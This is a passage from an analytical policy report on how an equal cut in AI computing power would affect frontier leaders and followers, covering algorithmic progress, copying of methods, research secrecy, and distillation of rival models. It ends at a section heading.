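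Suppose a new method has no effect on training runs of up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations but doubles the efficiency of a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. A leader training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations then has 20 times the effective compute of a follower training with 10<sup>25</sup>. After a 90 percent cut, neither benefits from the method, and the leader has only ten times as much. This applies only to methods that start to help near the frontier. A 90 percent cut takes training runs back to their size about 17 months earlier, and most present methods already worked at that size.

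The effect on discovery could be larger. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method that helps only at scale may seem to help little, or even do harm, in a small test. A leader without the compute for large tests might discard it. A follower is less likely to make this mistake if it can learn from what the leader has already tested.

Better data may be easier to find with small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. Developers can test ways of filtering text on models of this size, so a cut might slow that work less. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps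 small models more than large ones, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. Their experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

### How much of the lead is "secret sauce"

If leading developers are ahead because of private methods, they could still use those methods with whatever compute they had left after a cut. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much such methods matter. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to split the differences in scores into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, and a remainder for each model.

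At the frontier, compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. It relies on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, sixty times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues found that compute remained the main driver when they dropped such estimates. They also excluded reasoning models, whose gains depend less on training compute.

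Developers differed by up to 61-fold in how efficiently they used compute, but the frontier companies did not have the largest advantages. In the regression, Microsoft and Nvidia were about 60 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI about ten times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The OpenAI estimate is so imprecise that the company may have had no advantage at all. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the more and less efficient models of the same company, so knowing who developed a model does not reliably predict its efficiency.

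A cut would therefore take away the main source of frontier developers' past progress. Efficient training of smaller models would matter more, and some companies behind the frontier are good at it. But to overtake a leader with ten times their compute, they would need to be more than ten times as efficient, and a leader forced to train smaller models would also work on its efficiency.

### Which rate of progress applies to followers

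Estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a study from 2024. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
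|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pre-training methods at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the industry, 2023–2024 | Roughly 3-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute needed for the same performance | 2- to 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | About 10-fold |
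| Scher | Compute needed to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure progress, by the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or by the rise in capability on a fixed compute budget. A follower trying to match the leader's old model needs the first kind of progress, while a leader trying to surpass that model with less compute needs the second.

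Scher measured the first kind. For each level on a capability index, he drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by between about twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The median of these rates gives the 16-fold estimate, and an average weighted by his own judgement gives the 60-fold one. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the fast rates. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong but still thought the method overestimated catch-up, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the tests.

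Scher's rates are the most relevant to followers, but they come from years when leaders kept releasing better models that followers could learn from. A follower that had to make all its own discoveries would progress more slowly than these rates suggest. If the one-half rule holds, it would progress at about a third of these rates under a 90 percent cut.

### Whether scarcity helps followers

Followers might cope better with a cut because they're used to having few chips. Epoch AI grants that scarcity pushes developers to use compute efficiently and to try risky ideas, since a small developer loses less from a failed run than a large one does. DeepSeek, for example, invented a form of attention (the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another) and a method of reinforcement learning. Barnett similarly expects researchers under tight limits to turn to innovations that take less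 compute to develop.

However, an equal cut would put the leader under the same pressure to find better methods. Its training runs would be smaller too, so it would risk less by trying an unusual idea. Followers would start with more practice at working with limited compute, but the leader can read their papers and adopt what works. Past results also don't show that scarcity makes developers much more efficient. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

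Epoch AI thinks compute-rich developers are more likely to find new methods. They can run larger experiments and gain more from methods that work best at scale. They also probably have the best researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap remains about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

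Epoch AI acknowledges that these companies may not have needed their large compute budgets to make the discoveries. The Transformer, for example, was trained on eight chips, which even a small developer could have afforded. But this objection weakens only the part of the argument about experiments. Google's researchers would still have had their eight chips after a 99 percent cut. The leaders would keep their advantage in talent as long as they could pay for it, and their larger share of the remaining compute would let them test more ideas. Scarcity might narrow the difference in efficiency, but there is little reason to expect it to make followers better inventors than the leaders.

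### AI models as researchers

Leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from doing this were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even at a fixed compute ratio.

A cut would leave the weights of those models intact. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* multiplies the speed of research by a factor that rises with how capable the developer's model is. In its scenario, a model better than top human experts makes research ten times as fast as an automated coder does with the same compute. Under the one-half rule, a 99 percent cut in research compute makes research ten times slower, so the two effects cancel exactly. A leader that had such a model when the cut began could keep discovering methods at its old pace, while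 a follower with only an automated coder would slow tenfold. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress just by running, without large training runs.

According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, a follower with an equally good model would still have to develop workflows, pay for repeated runs and provide human oversight to keep up. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored, and that compute would be harder to spare during a cut.

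The leader would also be limited, because its models would have to share the remaining chips with the experiments they proposed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the limit of the available training compute. In that case, even excellent methods that automated researchers found during the cut might bring little benefit until the compute returned. And if extra research work achieves almost nothing without extra compute, as in the second model of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, running more copies of a very capable AI would add little, because most of them would lack the chips to test their ideas.

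## Copying leaders' methods

Denain and Wu point out that most research compute goes into exploration, so a follower that learns what works could skip much of the search and repeat the result with a fraction of the original compute. How much copying would help during a cut depends on that fraction, which varies with what the follower learns and with the models it already has.

### What each route gives a follower

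Developers who read a good paper can skip many experiments, but they still have to train the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it built its reasoning model R1, even includes some of the prompts and a breakdown of the roughly 800,000 examples used for fine-tuning. A developer with a strong base model could follow the method cheaply, but one without would first have to train a base model, which would cost many times more.

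An open model release also gives other developers the base model. Nvidia built its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Nvidia's reinforcement learning took 140,000 hours of chip time and used less than 1 percent as many operations as training the base model. Nvidia also trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so the method alone doesn't explain why it needed so little computing.

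Researchers who change jobs can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Their new employer avoids repeating those failures but must still do the final training run. Researchers usually reveal less in conversation, perhaps only which direction looks promising, so the company that learns of it has more experiments left to do. Conversation probably also helps leaders more than distant followers, since Epoch AI notes that knowledge spreading within a region favours the cluster of compute-rich companies around San Francisco.

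Inferring a method from a product's behaviour takes the most compute of these routes. The follower can see what is possible and may guess roughly how it works, but it has to test its guesses itself.

How much compute a thief needs depends on what is stolen. Stolen code helps about as much as hiring a well-informed recruit, because the thief must still train a model. Stolen weights are a finished model that runs on a few chips, so a cut in computing power would hardly reduce their value.

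### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, made by Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In an early example of copying from limited information, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release.

According to Epoch AI, the RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked from sets of related protein sequences, used attention, and had a three-dimensional structure module whose output rotated with its input. The team did not know the exact design, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or the training techniques. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

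RoseTTAFold, the copy, scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> training operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient design.

RoseTTAFold's training took four weeks on 64 chips, and the rest of the project, about six months, went into working out the method. With a tenth of the chips, the same training would have taken about nine months. The whole project would have taken about 15 months if none of the earlier work depended on chips, and almost six years if all of it did. Even a small academic project could therefore outlast a two-year cut if enough of its work depended on chips.

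### The reasoning models that followed o1

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted both models' results. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for R1 and perhaps 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

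Most of the operations in both estimates went into the base models, and DeepSeek had released its own, V3, in December 2024, so the estimates don't show that copying saved DeepSeek nine-tenths of the compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts V3's pre-training at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 55 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It estimates that the first round of reasoning training took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and that turning V3 into R1 cost around $1 million in total. Epoch AI concludes that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap base model.

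DeepSeek's own figures for the reasoning stage are lower still. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, after trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. That is about 142,000 hours of chip time, or about $285,000 at Epoch AI's price of $2 an hour. V3's pre-training took nearly 20 times as much chip time. Yet reasoning training is the innovation credited with a roughly tenfold gain, though the estimates in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* range from no gain to a hundredfold one.

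The table shows how long these training runs would take if their developers lost the same share of their chips. It assumes that DeepSeek could use its whole cluster of 2,048 chips for each job and that fewer chips would work just as efficiently.

| Training run | With all the chips | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, base model | 55 days | 18 months | 15 years |
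| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning stage | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| RoseTTAFold | 4 weeks | 9 months | 8 years |

A 99 percent cut would leave DeepSeek with about 20 chips, probably too few to train a model of V3's size. But after a 90 percent cut, a follower could still add a post-training method that needed little compute to a model it already had. If the cut lasted two years and the method required a new base model, the follower would spend most of that time training it.

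Copying post-training methods may already take more compute than it did in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1, almost certainly for reasoning training. Epoch AI thought that this stage could reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. A follower whose compute was cut might therefore struggle to repeat the best post-training of 2026. Methods that leaders discovered during the cut would take less compute to copy, because the leaders would also have had to make them work with limited compute.

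### Learning that it works, learning how, and training

The R1 figures cover only training. Before training, a follower has to learn that a method is worth pursuing and then work out how to use it.

Followers can learn that a method works with almost no compute, but they may need a leader to show its results first. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, yet several rivals released theirs only in the months after o1 appeared. *Model capabilities and four minute mile* compares this to running. After Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, five more runners did so within two years. The post also gives a less psychological reason why leading models are so close in quality, as their developers have roughly similar access to money and compute. Followers with a tenth of the compute might react more slowly to the same news.

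News of a success can also change what a company works on. According to a source quoted by AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

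Working out how to use a method can be quick for a developer that already has the right tools. DeepSeek, for example, had introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in earlier work. An author at Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. He finds this plausible, but the real lag was probably longer, because OpenAI had likely finished o1 some time before announcing it. Anthropic also had far more compute than most followers.

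A cut would slow the experiments and the training but hardly affect the spread of news. Leaders would also make fewer discoveries, so there would be less news to spread.

### Epoch AI's objections under a cut

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that copying methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. One of its reasons is that leaders copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. Researchers also move in both directions, such as from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities with little compute to companies with a lot.

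This objection holds up well under an equal cut. Immediately copying every new method would let a follower improve as fast as the leader, but no faster. It could close the gap only by also adopting methods that the leader already used when the cut began.

That backlog may be modest. In early 2025, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American frontier in the efficiency of its methods. Six months of progress multiplies efficiency by 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year, or by 3.2 if they improve tenfold. A leader would then have 17 to 32 times as much effective compute as a follower with a tenth of its chips and methods six months behind. If the follower copied the whole backlog, the leader would still have ten times as much because of its chips.

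Epoch AI also objects that a follower needs a new training run to use a copied method. Even if the follower understood the method on the day of release, the run might take three months, and the leader would move further ahead in the meantime. After a 90 percent cut in compute, the leader would advance less during those months, but the same run would take the follower ten times as long. For methods that require a new base model, the delay could last until the compute was restored. For post-training methods like R1's, the delay would be only weeks, so Epoch AI's objection is much weaker.

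The third objection is that copying has not freed MiniMax and Zhipu from running many experiments of their own. Denain and Wu reason that followers should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Zhipu's doesn't clearly fit it. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The spending figures also don't separate experiments that check a copied idea from those that search for a new one.

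If followers need many experiments to copy a method, the cut would slow their copying along with the leader's discoveries. If they are doing research whose results they could have copied, they could drop that research when chips become scarce. The leader is less able to do this, because it can't copy a method that nobody else has found. This is the best reason to think copying would narrow the gap during a cut, though it could not take followers past the leader.

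### What secrecy could achieve

Leaders could try to prevent copying by publishing less, stopping staff from moving to rivals and tightening security. Secrecy would probably protect them better during a cut than it does now. A follower that lacks a crucial detail has to find it by experiment, and with a tenth of the chips those experiments could take up to ten times as long.

Secrecy is hard to maintain, though, because people can memorise many methods. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, considers how to keep methods inside guarded data centres. The group guesses that about 47 percent of progress in methods would leak if researchers could go home at night, and about 14 percent if they had to live on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. It calls these estimates very rough and says it has no security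 expertise.

The estimates also depend on whether progress comes from better model designs or better training data. Someone who leaves a leading developer can remember a design but not a vast collection of improved data. If better data accounts for most of the progress, as Patel and Han's experiments on small models suggest, leaders can realistically protect more of it.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants governments to go much further and restrict what AI researchers may publish or tell each other. As a precedent, he cites American controls on military radar research since the Second World War. He accepts that research would slow down and considers this most of the benefit. But he concedes that if the US government withheld its knowledge, foreign powers would have a reason to invest more in their own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replies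 that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe. He is open to stricter rules if there is the political will and a way to limit that damage.

### Copying by design

The scenario itself, *AI 2040: Plan A*, takes almost the opposite approach, describing an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligent AI until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race.

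The *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes "total research transparency", under which frontier developers would make nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation public but keep the weights and much of the training data secret. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres, study models during training and run experiments on them. The plan estimates that about 67 percent of progress in methods would become public, and lists faster catch-up as a benefit because it spreads power among more companies and countries. Followers would also have more time to use the core algorithms, because transparency makes it easier for countries to agree on a slower pace of AI development.

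If governments combined this policy with an equal cut, followers would need far fewer experiments to figure out how a method works. They could learn from the leader's failures as well as its successes, which matters most when nobody has enough computing power to repeat them. They would still need their own chips to train a competing model, and the leader would still have more. Fogelson and colleagues show that this advantage would eventually fade on tests with a maximum score.

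Plan A is meant to slow the improvement of methods while developers keep adding chips. A commenter on the announcement proposes a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of compute while research on methods continues. Transparency would help followers more in that variant, because better methods would be the main remaining source of progress.

Leaders would have strong reasons to resist. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, supports full transparency but says it would essentially wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property. The United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the companies' work. Auditors bound to confidentiality could check a leader's work without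 passing its methods to rivals, so followers would gain much less than under Plan A.

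## Training on the outputs of leaders' models

Even if a leader kept all its methods secret, followers could learn from its models for as long as it sold access to them. They would do so by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and doesn't require knowing how the teacher works. Nobody objects when leading companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. The dispute in 2026 is about followers that distil a rival's model without permission.

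### From prompts to a trained student

The follower first chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants its model to learn, such as finding faults in a large program. The prompts have to be hard enough that the answers from the leader's model show something the follower's model can't already do. Some followers take prompts from their own customers' use of their models. Xiaomi, for example, saved coding sessions from users of its MiMo models and replayed them to Anthropic's model Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

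The follower then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the responses. A transcript of the reasoning behind an answer is more useful than the answer alone, because the student can learn the intermediate steps. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the most valuable data for this purpose.

Developers then filter the answers, because a student model also learns from wrong or badly written ones. A program can check much of the mathematics and code, and a model can score the rest. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 example in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper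 OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

The student learns to predict the teacher's responses word by word, much as it learned to predict ordinary text in pre-training. The original form of distillation trains the student to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't expose these probabilities. A follower can get them from an open-weight teacher but gets only text from a closed one.

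Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning, where the teacher can still write the tasks and grade the attempts. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). But the student has to generate the attempts itself, which Lambert says takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

### Why the student needs less compute

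A model may attempt a hard problem many times before it finds an approach that works, and every failed attempt uses computing power. Another model trained on its answers learns from the successful approach and skips much of the search. This shortcut has become more valuable as leaders rely more on trial and error. According to Hindustan Times, American companies spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

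The teacher model also runs on someone else's chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because a company with more money than chips can buy text instead of generating it itself. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to train repeatedly on the answer to one expensive query.

Training the student on that text takes little computing power. DeepSeek trained several students of R1 on 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) by Epoch AI's estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over those examples takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations for a student with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate for R1's first round of reasoning training is nearly 800 times as high.

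### How much students have gained

The R1 students are the best public example, because DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on outputs from the same teacher, R1. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (a collection of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
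|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The difference in size between them is also much larger than it appears in the table, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token. The smallest student still does well on MATH but gets barely a third of R1's score on AIME. On GPQA it scores not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

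These scores don't show how much of the students' ability came from R1. Hindustan Times reports on a study, published in July 2026, that measured a small model before and after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. That threefold improvement is on one test, in a subject where answers are easy to check.

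Epoch AI has tried to convert such gains into equivalent amounts of compute. Results from models distilled from R1 suggest that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because these estimates differ, Epoch AI is wary of using either test as a measure of general ability.

The evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can reduce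 the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

An estimate of the Chinese lag gives a similar figure. Hindustan Times puts Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the gap could almost double without distillation. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, another three to six months correspond to a two- to fourfold difference. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are rough and may rest on much the same evidence.

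### Where imitation stops

Small student models have less room for facts and lose some of their teachers' breadth. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

Benchmarks tend to hide this loss. A follower chooses which of the teacher's skills to copy and has a commercial reason to choose those that popular tests measure. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more likely to do well on particular benchmarks than in general. This may be one reason Chinese models trail by more on private tests than public ones.

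Adding a teacher's outputs to a training programme is also harder than it sounds. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, and he considers distillation a research problem in its own right. A follower therefore needs chips to run experiments that find out which data help.

The teacher's ability also limits the student, but less than people often assume. A student that only imitates can't learn to do what the teacher can't, but it can go further if it then learns from its own attempts. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. He thinks it unlikely that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier this way, but he doesn't rule it out. Anthropic had its own chips for the rest of the work on Sonnet, while a follower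 has fewer chips for that work.

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told its AI division not to distil any models from outside the company. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation essentially replicates what Claude can already do, and that it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass".

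The American outlet The Information gave a different reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both reasons may be true. ByteDance had earlier distilled from OpenAI's products, but it had had a policy against distilling closed models since 2023, so the ban was a smaller change than the headlines implied. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang acknowledged the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. The company can withstand falling behind because it has other income, unlike some of its Chinese rivals.

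### The campaigns of 2026

Most of what the public knows about distillation between rivals comes from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published much larger figures for five companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
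|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July, four-fifths of them by Alibaba. Several counts cover only two or three weeks, so the real totals may be higher.

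After the February disclosure, Lambert wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. A comparable dataset used for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. But by July, DeepSeek was collecting 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so at least his remark about DeepSeek is out of date.

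Followers also react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, instead bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter limits on their chips, so it has an interest in showing that their progress comes from other companies' models. Other sources give the accusations some support. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The Reuters review found Chinese researchers openly describing how they trained models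 on OpenAI's outputs.

The campaigns' effect is harder to measure. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic can't quantify them precisely. SCSP, an American think tank, estimates from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early that year. SCSP accepts that such scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering.

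An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In August the Communist Party's theoretical magazine, *Qiushi*, rejected the accusation of theft and presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to the whole world.

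### Blocking the harvest

Anthropic's defences make distillation more expensive and the results less useful. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full transcript. Anthropic also checks the identity of suspicious customers, bans accounts it links to distillers, and charges for requests even when it blocks them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that the figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning.

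That would be a large reduction, but it might still leave enough to train on. If the 190 million exchanges fell by the same share, between 2 and 19 million would remain. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 20 to 190 billion tokens, at least five times as many as DeepSeek used to train the R1 student models. The comparison is rough, because nobody has published how much of the data collected earlier was reasoning.

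The defences also protect only one company's models, so distillers can switch to another's. Zhipu wanted to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic has said its new measures may not work for long, according to Hindustan Times. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access through so many channels.

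### Distillation with a tenth of the chips

A cut in computing power would affect the steps of distillation unevenly. Training on text that a follower already has would remain feasible even after a deep cut. Suppose a follower has 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek's cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak speed. It could train a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of teacher text in about eight hours. This would take about three days with a tenth of the chips and about a month with a hundredth, though the model might not fit on 20 chips.

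Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a tighter limit on Chinese compute could seriously impair distillation, because followers need a minimum amount of compute to do it well. The paper gives no figure for that minimum. Judging by the arithmetic, the need probably comes from the steps around the imitation, such as experimenting with the data and having the student learn from its own attempts, which would take ten times as long after a 90 percent cut. A follower could therefore copy what a teacher writes almost as easily as before, but it would struggle to turn the copy into a model as reliable as the teacher on long tasks.

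Leaders' outputs would be harder to get, because leaders would have fewer chips for serving customers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's defences against distillation might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If the blocked customers used a similar share of the computing power that serves Claude, the same traffic would take up 50 to 70 percent of what was left after a 90 percent cut. A company in that position would have a strong reason to block distillers even if it didn't mind being copied.

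Prices would also rise, partly because followers would bid for access. Lambert's point that buying outputs is a substitute for buying chips would apply to nearly every developer, since they would all have more money than they could spend on computing power. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens used to train the R1 students would cost $100,000, and 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million. If prices rose a hundredfold, the smaller set would cost $10 million and the larger one $250 million, which is more than MiniMax spent on computing power for research in the whole period its filings cover. Followers could still afford small, carefully chosen sets of examples, but not the indiscriminate mass collection of 2026.

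Small sets would not take long to collect either. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At one percent of that pace, a follower would need less than a month to gather 800,000 examples.

Followers would also keep the model outputs they had collected before the cut. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would amount to nearly 2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times the size of Olmo 3's set. Such a collection normally loses value quickly because better teacher models appear every few months, but it would lose value more slowly during a cut because the leaders would have less compute to train them. Followers could also sell their collections to one another, and the market in which SenseTime bought its transcripts would probably grow.

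Followers could also still train on the outputs of open-weight models, and no company could cut off their access to these models. But a follower would have to run them on its own reduced stock of chips, and it would learn from them only what the best open models can do.

Followers now use leaders' models for development work as well as distillation. Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and work on the design of its models, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software. Followers can't store this help in advance and need access every day, so scarcity would hurt them more in this work than in training.

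### How far distillation would close the gap

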